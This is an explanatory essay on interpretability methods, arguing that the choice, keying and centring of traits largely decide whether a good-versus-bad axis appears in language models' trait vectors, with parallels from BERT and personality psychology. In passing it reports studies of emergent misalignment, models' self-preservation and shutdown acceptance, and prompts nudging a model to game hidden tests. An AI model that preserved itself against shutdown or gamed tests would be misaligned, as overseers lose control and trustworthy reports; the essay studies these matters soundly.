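# How the choice of traits studied builds a good-versus-bad factor into interpretability results

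## Trait vectors and the claim that models have a good-versus-bad axis

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one) as they write. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn how a model produces its behaviour. A trait vector is a list of numbers that records how activations differ between text that shows a character trait and text that lacks it or shows the opposite. Since 2025, researchers have extracted trait vectors for cruelty, flattery, humour and several hundred other traits. Some have also asked what the vectors have in common, and one answer is that many of them share a direction that separates good traits from bad.

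That answer depends heavily on the trait list, the set of traits a study chose to extract and compare. If a researcher lists only vices, whatever the vectors share will look like badness, because the list has no other kinds of traits that could show otherwise.

### Extracting a trait vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues set out the standard method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and later papers restate it with small changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the trait "evil" as its running example. The researcher writes two opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions given to the model before a conversation starts. One calls for evil behaviour and the other for harmless behaviour. The model then answers the same questions under both prompts. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full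 of cash, and the evil answer is to keep the money and return the wallet empty. Because the questions are the same, any part of the activations related to wallets or neighbours should appear under both prompts and mostly cancel.

Models do not always follow such instructions, so a second model scores each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The pipeline keeps only responses that pass a threshold on both scores. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives the size of the original pipeline: five pairs of system prompts for each trait, forty questions (half for extraction, half for later evaluation) and ten responses to each combination of prompt and question. The extraction questions therefore produce 1,000 responses for each side of the prompt pairs before filtering. A strong language model writes the prompts,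 the questions and the judge's rubric.

What remains is averaging and subtraction. For each surviving response the researcher takes the activations at one layer of the model (a model processes text through a stack of layers) and averages them over the response's tokens. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the result as

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

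where $D_t^+$ is the set of responses that express trait $t$, $D_t^-$ is the set that do not, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over response $x$. If a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) over the evil responses and (1, 1) over the harmless ones, the trait vector would be (4, 1). Real vectors are longer. Those that Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, took from a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, have 3,584 entries.

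Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it writes makes the trait stronger or weaker. Owain Evans, who worked on the original method, compares the vector to a knob in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He adds that a knob for evil lets researchers control the trait but doesn't show how the model represents something so complicated.

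Researchers using this recipe can make the negative side show either the opposite of the trait or just its absence. Geng and colleagues always use two named poles, such as joyful and miserable, and keep only responses that the judge scores above 70 or below 30. The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sides, so if the evil answers are ruder as well as more harmful, the "evil" vector includes rudeness.

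The filter can also remove traits from the list. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract "evil" from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the evil responses, so they dropped the trait. Geng and colleagues found that only naming a negative trait tended to suppress answers, so they had the model play fictional characters known for the trait. They still lost 29 of their 414 traits because they lacked usable scenarios or responses.

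### Comparing many vectors at once

Suppose a model has just two activations and a researcher has extracted four trait vectors: cruel (4, 1), dishonest (4, −1), formal (0, 2) and chatty (0, −2). These numbers are invented for illustration.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88, for cruel and dishonest, 0.24 for cruel and formal, and −1 for formal and chatty.

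A principal component is a direction along which a set of vectors varies most, after the removal of any earlier such directions. Each component stands at right angles to the others, and they come, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) puts it, ordered by explanatory power. In the example the first component is the horizontal axis, where cruel and dishonest have their large entries. Its variance share is the percentage of all the variation in the set that it accounts for. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the formula

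$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

in which $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the squared entries along component $i$. Horizontally that sum is 16 + 16 + 0 + 0 = 32, and vertically it is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so the first component has a share of 32/42, or 76%. The same paper condenses the shares into an effective number of directions, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which falls towards 1 as a single direction comes to dominate. Here it is about 1.6.

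A trait's loading is how strongly, and with which sign, it lies along a shared direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use loadings to interpret their components, measuring each loading as the cosine between a vector and the component. In the example here, cruel and dishonest both load at 0.97 on the horizontal axis, while formal and chatty load at 0. Components have no names of their own, so the researcher names each one after looking at the traits with the highest loadings. The name here would probably be "badness", based on two traits.

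Keying is the choice of which pole of a trait counts as positive. If the researcher lists "honest" instead of "dishonest", the model stays the same, but the vector flips to (−4, 1), its loading becomes −0.97, and its cosine with "cruel" changes from 0.88 to −0.88.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports the cosines between vectors for the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality psychologists use most. Neuroticism has a negative cosine with each of the other four traits, between −0.41 and −0.55. The other six cosines are positive, though one is barely above zero. Reversing the neuroticism vector so that it points toward emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive. A reader who saw only the reversed version might conclude that the five traits share a common factor, without noticing that each trait is now named by its more flattering pole.

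Centring means subtracting the average of all the trait vectors before computing the components, as Lu and colleagues do. Geng and colleagues point out that flipping a trait reverses its loading and leaves the underlying geometry alone. That is exactly right for uncentred vectors. With centring, a flip also moves the average, and the components can change with it:

| Trait | As extracted | Centred | "Honest" in place of "dishonest", then centred |
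|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| Dishonest / honest | (4, −1) | (2, −1) | (−4, 0.5) |
| Formal | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1.5) |
| Chatty | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) | (0, −2.5) |
| Variance share of first component | 76% | 62% | 78% |

In the middle column, formal and chatty sit at −2 on the horizontal axis, opposite cruel, which makes them look like virtues. They are there only because centring subtracted the list's average, which was bad. If the list contained only cruel and dishonest, with their original keying, centring would subtract the entire horizontal part and the badness axis would vanish from the results. A published variance share is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers keyed the traits and whether they centred the vectors.

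### The claim, and three things it can mean

The claim is that one good-versus-bad direction dominates a model's dispositions, so that traits such as honesty, kindness and harmlessness largely rise and fall together. Much of the interest in this claim comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further) to write insecure code, and it also began to praise Nazis and express a wish to harm people. A 2025 Quanta Magazine article, which drew on comments from Sara Hooker, head of the research institute Cohere Labs, gave the popular interpretation that AI seems at some level to separate good things from bad, without preferring either.

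Petrova and Burden (2026) make a behavioural version of the claim in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They ran 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as resisting flattery and accepting shutdown, and had a judge model score each response from 1 to 5. The first principal component of the scores explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence.

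The factor describes how models differ from one another, though, and a model could score high or low on it without having any such axis among its activations. They note that the factor may simply reflect developers applying similar training to every behaviour at once. It also correlates at 0.72 with a general index of capability. Keying is also a problem for self-preservation, the one behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113). They take this loading to mean that better-aligned models preserve themselves less. On a scale where 5 means the model handled the scenario perfectly, it would mean the reverse, unless they reversed the scoring for that behaviour.

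Petrova and Burden infer that, if the claim is true, training on one good property may carry over to others, so developers need not fix every fault separately. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against superintelligent AI, also describes the correlation as minor good news for tuning today's models. The link also works in the other direction, as the insecure code example shows, so a small fault in the training data could spoil a model's conduct everywhere.

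But such transfer does not require a single axis. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that training on a response makes the model's assistant character more like whoever would have given it. A person who slips flaws into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. On this account, the model shifts towards a type of character, and there could be many types. The transfer may also be less uniform than either account suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data, the less fine-tuned models misbehaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

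The claim that models have a good-versus-bad axis combines three statements that need different evidence. The weakest is that some direction in the activations separates many desirable traits from undesirable ones. This has decent support. Researchers at OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" direction in GPT-4o that strengthens or suppresses emergent misalignment when they steer along it. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction from one misaligned fine-tune of a Qwen model reduced misbehaviour in fine-tunes on other datasets.

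It is much less clear whether there is only one such direction. In the same work, a deliberately minimal add-on trained to produce misalignment learned a direction whose cosine similarity with the main one was just 0.04. Li and colleagues compared directions across more varied training data and found cosine similarities ranging from about 0.8 to below zero. In one test, they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and the model misbehaved more.

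A stronger claim is that this direction is the first principal component of the model's traits and explains much more of the variation than the second. Successful steering cannot establish this, because a direction can strongly control behaviour and still account for a small share of the variation in a set of trait vectors. That share also depends on which traits are in the set. In the four-trait example, adding another vector like cruel would raise the first component's share, while adding another like formal would lower it, even though the model would be the same.

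The claim that the direction is moral in content could be false even if the direction were both real and the largest. Valence is how good or bad people judge a trait to be, and "good" can mean socially desirable, pleasant, or morally right. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) computed vectors for emotions in two open models and found that the first component follows human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Grief, for example, rates low on that scale but isn't considered immoral.

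A comparison by Li and colleagues raises the same doubt about misalignment. The direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which are hard to see as moral failings. They attribute the match to format, since both datasets consist of ordinary chat, and when they rewrote the tastes as computer code, the cosine fell to −0.12. *If Anyone Builds It* also questions the moral reading, because a direction could track goodness in familiar cases while giving too much weight to social consensus.

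The claim about size depends most directly on the trait list, and researchers have drawn up their lists in very different ways. Chen and colleagues began with evil, sycophancy and hallucination, all faults that developers want to prevent. Petrova and Burden took their behaviours from documented AI incidents, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and the safety literature. Lu and colleagues used a list of 240 traits drawn up for their study. Zeng and colleagues chose 53 traits from earlier research and made sure that each of their four domains included both desirable and undesirable ones. Geng and colleagues took theirs from a public quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. Interpreting the first component therefore starts with knowing which traits were on the list and who chose them.

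## How a one-sided trait list produces the factor

Suppose a researcher extracts vectors for eight vices, such as cruelty, dishonesty and greed, and finds that the first principal component explains almost four times as much variation as the second. This result doesn't establish that badness is the main thing the model represents about character. A small algebraic model shows why, and what the result does support.

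### A model with one shared direction

Scale every trait vector to length 1 and split it into two parts. One part lies along an evaluative direction $g$, which points towards badness, and the other is unique to the trait:

$$v_i = e_i\,g + \sqrt{1-e_i^2}\;u_i$$

The number $e_i$ is the trait's evaluative loading: positive for vices, negative for virtues and zero for value-neutral traits, such as formality, where neither pole is clearly better. Its square is the fraction of the vector's squared length that comes from evaluation. The unique parts $u_i$ stand at right angles to $g$ and to one another. That is an idealisation, but a reasonable one in a large space. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions that Geng and colleagues worked with typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Evaluation is then the only thing two traits have in common, and their cosine is

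$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = e_i\,e_j$$

If every vice has a loading of 0.5, only a quarter of each vector is evaluative, and any two vices have a cosine of 0.25. For comparison, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.26 between six directions, each detecting one category of moral content, such as care or loyalty. Those directions track the topic of a text rather than whether the conduct in it is good, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

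Without centring, a list of $n$ traits with the same loading $e$ gives these variance shares:

$$\text{first component} = \frac{1+(n-1)e^2}{n}, \qquad \text{each of the others} = \frac{1-e^2}{n}$$

For the eight vices, the first component's share is 34.4% and each of the others has 9.4%. The first component leads by a wide margin even though three quarters of every vector has nothing to do with evaluation. A longer list of vices makes the lead look even larger. With 100 vices, the first component's share falls to 25.8%, but each of the others has only 0.75%, so the first is 34 times as large as the second.

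Now change the list and leave the language model alone. Replacing four vices with four virtues, each with a loading of −0.5, has no effect on the uncentred share. Adding eight value-neutral traits that are unrelated to evaluation and to each other halves it, to 17.2%. The loadings don't move. Each good or bad trait still has a cosine of 0.59 with the component, positive or negative, and each neutral trait has a cosine of zero. (The figure is 0.59 and not 0.5 because the component also absorbs a little of each trait's unique part.)

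Finally, suppose the eight neutral traits instead share a style factor, with loadings of 0.6 for four of them and −0.6 for the other four. Style then explains the most variance, at 22.0%, and evaluation comes second, still at 17.2%.

| Trait list | Largest component | Share, uncentred | Share, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bad traits | Evaluation (no leader once centred) | 34.4% | 14.3% |
| Four good, four bad | Evaluation | 34.4% | 37.9% |
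| Four good, four bad, eight unrelated neutral | Evaluation | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| Four good, four bad, eight neutral that share a style factor | Style (evaluation second) | 22.0% (evaluation 17.2%) | 23.0% (evaluation 18.0%) |

### What a list of vices cannot reveal

On a list of eight vices, badness is constant, and so is everything else the eight have in common. For example, a chatbot has to play a character unlike its usual self to act out any vice. Suppose each vector has a loading of 0.3 on badness and 0.4 on playing an unfamiliar part. The cosine between any two vices is then 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, as before. The variance shares are also unchanged, so no analysis of those eight vectors alone could distinguish this case from the one where badness accounts for all of the similarity. A harsh tone would cause the same problem if all eight vices shared it.

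Vices differ in how bad they are, so even a list of only vices can provide some evidence that the component tracks badness. It would do so if cruelty loaded higher than laziness and people also judged cruelty to be worse. But such a list covers only half the scale, from very bad to mildly bad. The worst traits are probably also the ones a chatbot is least used to portraying, so the component could be tracking unfamiliarity instead.

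A rival factor also needs enough traits to show up. One style trait on a list of vices can't form a shared direction, and two can form only a small one. The squared entries along the evaluative component add up to 2.75 for the eight vices. For two style traits the sum could never exceed 2, even if their vectors were identical, so style would come second however strongly the model represented it. With loadings of 0.6, it takes six style traits to overtake the eight vices.

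So whether evaluation is the dominant factor depends on the list of traits as well as the model. In the table, evaluation drops from a clear first place to second, even though the model represents good and bad traits the same way throughout.

Something similar happens with real activations. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) looked for arousal, which is how agitated or calm an emotion is, among the principal components of emotion vectors. With 171 emotions, arousal was the second component. With only 45 of those emotions, it dropped to third in all six model variants, though it still matched human ratings with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. The second and third components were nearly equal in size, so a modest change to the list was enough to swap them. Large gaps are harder to overturn, but the example of the eight vices shows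 that a researcher can also create a large gap by listing more traits of the same kind.

### Renaming traits changes the centred result

Centring completely removes the evaluative factor from the eight vices, as it would from a list of only "cruel" and "dishonest". Before centring, the first component accounts for 34.4% of the variance, all of it from the average vector. Subtracting that vector leaves seven equal components, each with 14.3% of the remaining variance.

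A researcher could bring the factor back by renaming some of the traits, because each reversed vector makes the average less purely bad:

| Vices renamed as virtues, out of eight | First component, uncentred | First component, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 34.4% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 37.9% |

The uncentred column stays constant because the calculation multiplies each vector by itself, which cancels any minus sign. The centred column goes from no factor to the largest share in the table, although the only change is which pole of each trait the researcher wrote down first.

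The last row is also the "four good, four bad" list from the earlier table. In this model, a list with equal numbers of virtues and vices is the same as a list of vices with half of them renamed as their opposites. Balancing good against bad keeps centring from removing the evaluative factor, but only including traits with small evaluative loadings makes other factors more likely to appear. The equivalence is exact when each vector runs between two named poles. If a study instead compares each trait with a neutral baseline, it must extract "honest" separately, and the resulting vector may not be the exact opposite of the one for "dishonest".

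Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, describes whether to centre as an open question and points out that centring discards information about how far the data lie from the origin. But for trait vectors, some of that information is unwanted. If the extraction method adds a shared element to every vector, such as the activations that go with playing a part, an uncentred analysis counts that element as a component, possibly the first. Researchers can avoid guessing which analysis to use by publishing both the centred and uncentred results along with the keying.

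### Does the list create the factor?

In the model, a list of vices produces a badness factor only if the vices' vectors already have something in common. If every evaluative loading is set to zero, the eight vices have cosines of zero with one another, all eight components have equal shares of 12.5%, and there is no factor to interpret. It is therefore too strong to say that the list produces the factor "by construction".

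The list guarantees only that the first uncentred component will have loadings of the same sign on all the vices, provided every cosine between their vectors is positive, however small. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices with no negative entries, and Honeine notes that it no longer holds once the data are centred. Finding such a component is therefore not much of a discovery, although its size could be informative.

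Psychologists have argued about the same point in intelligence research for a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor called *g* (unrelated to the direction $g$ above). *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a blog essay by a statistician, argues that positive correlations guarantee such a factor as a matter of algebra, whatever caused them. The essay notes that the algebra does not determine the factor's size, but shows by simulation that the factor is often fairly large. Across a thousand sets of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. When the correlations ranged only from 0 to 0.5, it still described 29%.

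The essay's other simulation does more to weaken the case for a single shared direction. It uses a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1914, in which each test draws on a large random sample of independent abilities. With 11 tests and 2,766 abilities, one factor described 48% of the variance in the first run and an average of 29% over a thousand runs, even though only three abilities were used in all 11 tests.

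Three vices are enough to show how this could happen with trait vectors. Suppose cruelty and greed share a disregard for others, greed and dishonesty share scheming, and dishonesty and cruelty share hostility. If each vice is an equal mixture of its two ingredients, every pair has a cosine of 0.5 and the first component explains 66.7% of the variation. A researcher would probably name this component "badness", but no single ingredient is present in all three vices.

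Real trait vectors also overlap in ways that have little to do with good and bad. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". If these traits overlapped only because they were good or bad, "outgoing" would have to count as bad, like "careless". An axis from restrained to impulsive fits the three cosines better. *PERSONA* attributes the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text.

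A one-sided list can therefore support the claim that a model represents evaluation if evidence from outside the list shows that evaluation is what the traits have in common. For example, a researcher could check that virtues extracted separately fall on the opposite side and value-neutral traits fall near the middle. But analyzing the list alone cannot show that evaluation is the dominant factor, because the list contains too few traits related to other factors.

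The list also cannot show that the evaluation is moral, and there is direct evidence that it might not be. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) computed a direction from the difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions of sentences, some about morality and some about other norms. In all 14 models, adding this direction affected the moral and non-moral sentences alike. A second direction separated moral norms from the other norms, but adding it where the model had to pass judgment did not specifically affect the moral sentences. A model may use much the same direction for "you shouldn't do that" whether or not the fault is moral.

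### The "moral direction" of 2021

The best-known early case predates trait vectors. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They inserted each verb from a list into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it good behaviour to …?". They used a version of BERT adapted for whole sentences to turn each question into a vector, then averaged the ten vectors for each verb. Finally, they computed the principal components of these averages and named the first one the "moral direction".

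A phrase's position along the direction correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students who judged whether one should do what the phrase described, and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. When the team used the direction to pick the more acceptable of two statements, it was right 84% of the time. It also helped to filter toxic text out of another model's writing. These results are good evidence that BERT represents some kind of evaluation.

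The verb list, however, was not neutral. Schramowski and colleagues took verbs that an earlier scoring method had marked as positive or negative and added some that fell in between. Their supplement lists 64 verbs (the main text gives 54). Of the 64, 24 are clearly favourable, such as "smile", "cherish" and "congratulate", 24 are clearly unfavourable, such as "murder", "torture" and "slander", and 16 are a mixture that includes "eat", "travel" and "lie". Three quarters of the list therefore sat near one end or the other of the scale that the analysis later found. All ten questions also ask for approval or permission, which pushed the results towards the same scale.

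*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), which extended the method to five languages, explains that only the verb changes between questions, so value judgments are the most salient difference left for the first component to capture. This is a sensible way to isolate an evaluative direction, and it becomes a problem only if someone reads the component's rank as a discovery about the model.

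To their credit, Schramowski and colleagues tested their choice of verbs. They drew three random sets of 64 from the 1,000 most common English verbs and repeated the analysis:

| Verb list | Share of first component | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Selected verbs | 25.6% | 0.78 |
| Random set 1 | 14.6% | 0.64 |
| Random set 2 | 15.5% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.1% | −0.01 |

They present this comparison as a justification for the selected verbs, but it is more interesting as a test of how much the result depends on that selection. In two of the three random sets, the first component still followed human approval fairly well. Evaluation therefore seems to be a large part of how BERT represents actions, at least when the question asks for a judgment. In the third set, the first component was about as large but had nothing to do with approval, so whether evaluation comes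 first depends on the verbs chosen.

Their other check is less informative because it used a second list with the same slant as the first. They built this list from different verbs, again from sets of things one should and shouldn't do, and the first components of the two lists correlated at 0.92. This shows that the direction doesn't depend on particular words, but we can't infer much from it about what a different kind of list would produce.

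Selecting items that fit a factor and then measuring the factor on those items is circular, and can inflate the share of variance the factor describes. *g, a Statistical Myth* reports a simulation with random correlations in which a single factor described 56% of the variance across five variables. Dropping the variable that fit worst raised this to 68%.

Variance shares can still help compare models when the trait list is held fixed. The same approach applied to an older sentence encoder, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, gave first and second components that explained only 12.1% and 7.9% of the variance. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that BERT has the more prominent moral direction. Such a comparison is much safer than interpreting either model's percentage alone.

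"Moral" may not be the right name for this direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, BERT's direction gave "greeting" a score of 0.8, "helping" 0.5 and "helping old people" just 0.1, although human participants rated "helping old people" at 0.8 or 0.9. The verbs at the top of the scale, such as "congratulate", "compliment" and "smile", are more friendly than virtuous, so the direction may reflect pleasantness as much as ethics. Hämmerl and colleagues found that models scored in this way rely heavily on individual words and misread negation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different moral concerns instead of one continuum based on harm.

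The recipe also produces factors unrelated to morality. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, applied it to lists of countries and jobs. With 40 European countries, the first component almost always separated East from West, and its average correlation with national income ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across four models. This happened even when the sentences said only that someone came from the country. With 60 jobs, half of them chosen for high prestige and half for low, the first component sorted the two groups with 85% to 93% accuracy. In three of the four models, the job axis was almost unrelated to the country axis. The job result doesn't show that prestige is the main dimension of BERT-like models, because the jobs were chosen to differ in prestige.

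### Seven emotional framings

A more recent example uses vectors much closer to trait vectors. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming tasks that are impossible as stated, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. After its first attempt, the model received a follow-up message in one of eight emotional framings: calm, pressure, urgency, approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat. Usman averaged the final-layer activations over 20 runs for each framing, subtracted the average for calm from the other seven, then scaled the resulting vectors to length 1 and centred them.

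The first component explained 59.5% of the variation and the second 16.8%. To interpret the first, Usman labelled pressure, threat and shame as negative and curiosity and encouragement as positive, then took the difference between the averages of the two groups. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with the first component. He describes the axis as resembling valence.

Part of the 59.5% comes from having so few vectors. After centring, seven vectors can vary in only six dimensions, so each component would explain 16.7% of the variance if all were equal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for six emotions, where two of five equal components would explain 40%. Usman's figure is still far above the 16.7% baseline, so the seven framings share a strong axis.

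The cosine of 0.951 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Usman built the positive-negative direction from five of the seven vectors that had produced the component. Two random directions in the full activation space would be almost at right angles, but these two must lie within the same six dimensions, where the typical cosine between random directions is about 0.4. A component that holds 59.5% of the variation will also align with most contrasts between the vectors. A fairer test would fix the labels in advance, apply them to new framings, and compare the match with those from other ways of dividing the vectors.

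The labels also correlate with the content of the messages. The encouraging message says that honesty is the right move, and the curious one acknowledges that the task is impossible. The pressure message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable, and the threat mentions that nobody is checking the hidden tests. An axis from "admit the problem" to "get the tests to pass" would divide these four framings the same way as an axis from pleasant to unpleasant. If anything, the two framings that Usman left unlabelled, approval and urgency, support the first interpretation. Approval is about impressing senior colleagues and urgency is about a system failure, but they share a demand to ship something, and their cosine with each other is 0.957.

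Usman is careful about most of this. He calls the analysis exploratory, says he assigned the labels after the fact, and notes that the calm baseline has a meaning of its own. The calm message asks for the most truthful answer, so every vector partly measures a departure from that request. Readers may still repeat the two striking numbers without these qualifications.

A longer list gives a better idea of how large a valence axis might be. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computed principal components for 171 emotion vectors in one of Google's Gemma models. The first component again ran from pleasant to unpleasant, with "optimistic" and "cheerful" at one end and "terrified" at the other. It explained 26.7% of the variance, against 13.4% for the second. The 26.7% isn't directly comparable with the 59.5% found across seven framings, because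 the models and methods differ. But it is stronger evidence of a leading valence axis, because many more kinds of variation could have formed the first component.

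## What personality psychology learned from changing its trait lists

Psychologists ran into this problem decades before anyone extracted a trait vector. They also start from a list of traits and look for what the traits share, and the first factor they find often separates good traits from bad ones. Since the 1960s they have varied the lists, reworded the items and argued over what this factor means.

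*A Multidimensional Approach to the Structure of Personality Impressions* (Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan, 1968) is an early study and one of the closest in design to the work on trait vectors. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to sort about sixty trait words into groups, so that each group described one person. They then mapped the traits, placing those that people often grouped together close to each other. Two evaluative directions crossed the map. One ran from socially bad traits, such as cold and unsociable, to socially good ones, such as warm and helpful. The other ran from intellectually bad traits, such as foolish and clumsy, to intellectually good ones, such as skilful and determined.

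Goodness therefore came in at least two kinds, and a cold but brilliant scientist would score high on one and low on the other. The second direction could hardly have appeared if the list had contained only social virtues and vices. More recently, Koch, Smith and colleagues tested a similar scheme in five studies with 7,972 participants. Their scheme groups friendliness with morality on one axis and ability with assertiveness on the other. An axis that looks moral may therefore reflect a good deal of friendliness.

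### Which words go on the list

Most personality research uses ratings instead of sorting. Hundreds of people rate themselves, or someone they know, on each trait, and two traits count as similar if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The researcher extracts components from these correlations, as one would from cosines, and then usually rotates the axes until each trait loads mainly on one of them. Rotation redistributes the explained variance without changing the total, so one large evaluative component can end up spread over five factors, each with a good end and a bad end.

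Personality psychologists drew their trait lists from dictionaries. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert extracted 17,954 English words for describing people. They considered purely evaluative words, such as "desirable" and "exceptional", less relevant to personality than words for stable traits, and most later researchers left evaluative words out. Using lists without them, studies in six European languages found roughly the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and a less consistent fifth factor, usually intellect. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) reviews this history and examines how much the result depends on which words are included.

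Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller had already tried including evaluative words in a trait list. In 1987 they took the first suitable adjective from each of about 400 randomly chosen dictionary pages and had 585 students rate themselves on these words. They found seven factors, of which five corresponded to the Big Five and two were purely evaluative. Positive Valence included words like "outstanding" and "important", and Negative Valence included "evil" and "vicious". Earlier researchers could not have found these two factors because they had removed the words that form them.

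Saucier thought that sampling pages was a poor way to choose words. It picks up rarities such as "rhadamanthine" and misses many common words that crowd together on a few pages, such as those beginning with "self-" or "un-". He started instead from the 500 adjectives that people find most familiar. Fifteen judges sorted them into dispositions, temporary states, social evaluations and physical appearance, and 700 adults then rated themselves on all of them. Another 201 people rated an acquaintance. Because everyone rated every word, he could change the list while keeping the raters and their answers the same:

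| Word list | Number of words | Broad factors that were stable |
|---|---|---|
| All adjectives | 500 | Big Five, Attractiveness, a factor of insults |
| All except appearance words | 455 | Same seven |
| Dispositions, broadly defined | 252 | Big Five |
| Dispositions and states | 239 | Big Five |

Positive Valence did not reappear as a separate factor. The 500 words included 14 that earlier studies had linked to it. Nine of these, including "exceptional" and "gifted", loaded mainly on intellect, and the other five, including "admirable" and "impressive", on attractiveness. Saucier argues that some of the earlier lists had too few words about intelligence and appearance to reveal this split. This is the clearest precedent for the worry about trait vectors, because a factor that looked purely evaluative separated into intellect and attractiveness once the list had enough words for both.

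Negative Valence fared better, although Saucier doubted the name. Its highest-loading words included "evil", "corrupt" and "cruel", but "homeless" and "blind" also loaded on it, while "stingy", "careless" and "snobbish" hardly did. The high-loading words are all ones that few people apply to themselves. Almost everyone gives them the lowest ratings, and words with ratings skewed in the same direction tend to correlate. The 20 words with the most skewed ratings all loaded at 0.30 or above. Rarity can therefore be mistaken for badness in these ratings, as unfamiliarity can in studies of a chatbot's vices.

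The factor also depended on how Saucier prepared the data. He normally standardised each person's answers, which removes differences in how people use the rating scale. When he skipped this step, Negative Valence disappeared from the self-ratings but remained in the ratings of acquaintances. The choice between centred and uncentred trait vectors can have a similarly large effect.

One of Saucier's results counts against the idea that the factors found depend entirely on the word list. Before rotation, the first component in all four lists ran from words like "confident", "cheerful" and "optimistic" to words like "insecure", "moody" and "selfish". Its stability coefficients, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.89 or higher across lists and samples. Saucier notes that it resembles a general evaluation factor. But the four lists overlapped heavily, and even the two narrow ones included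 many words as evaluative as "kind-hearted" and "selfish". He varied the types of good and bad words but did not test a list of neutral ones.

Repeating a study with the same list in a new population is an even weaker test. *The Big Seven Factor Model of Personality Description* reports that a Spanish version of a questionnaire for Tellegen and Waller's seven factors largely reproduced the American structure among 435 people in Spain. But the items had already been chosen to measure those seven factors. Saucier prefers studies that draw a new list from each language. He found only a modest match in one such study, in Hebrew, which had been reported as support for the seven factors. Its "Negative Valence" factor ran from virtues to vices, and its "Positive Valence" factor looked to him more like intellect.

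### Making the same traits sound neutral

Swapping words changes both which traits are on the list and how desirable they are. Martin Bäckström and Fredrik Björklund, psychologists at Lund University, tried to change only the desirability. They wanted to explain the general factor of personality, a single factor ranked above the Big Five traits. When researchers score neuroticism as emotional stability, people's scores on the five traits usually correlate positively, and some psychologists take this as a sign of one real underlying trait.

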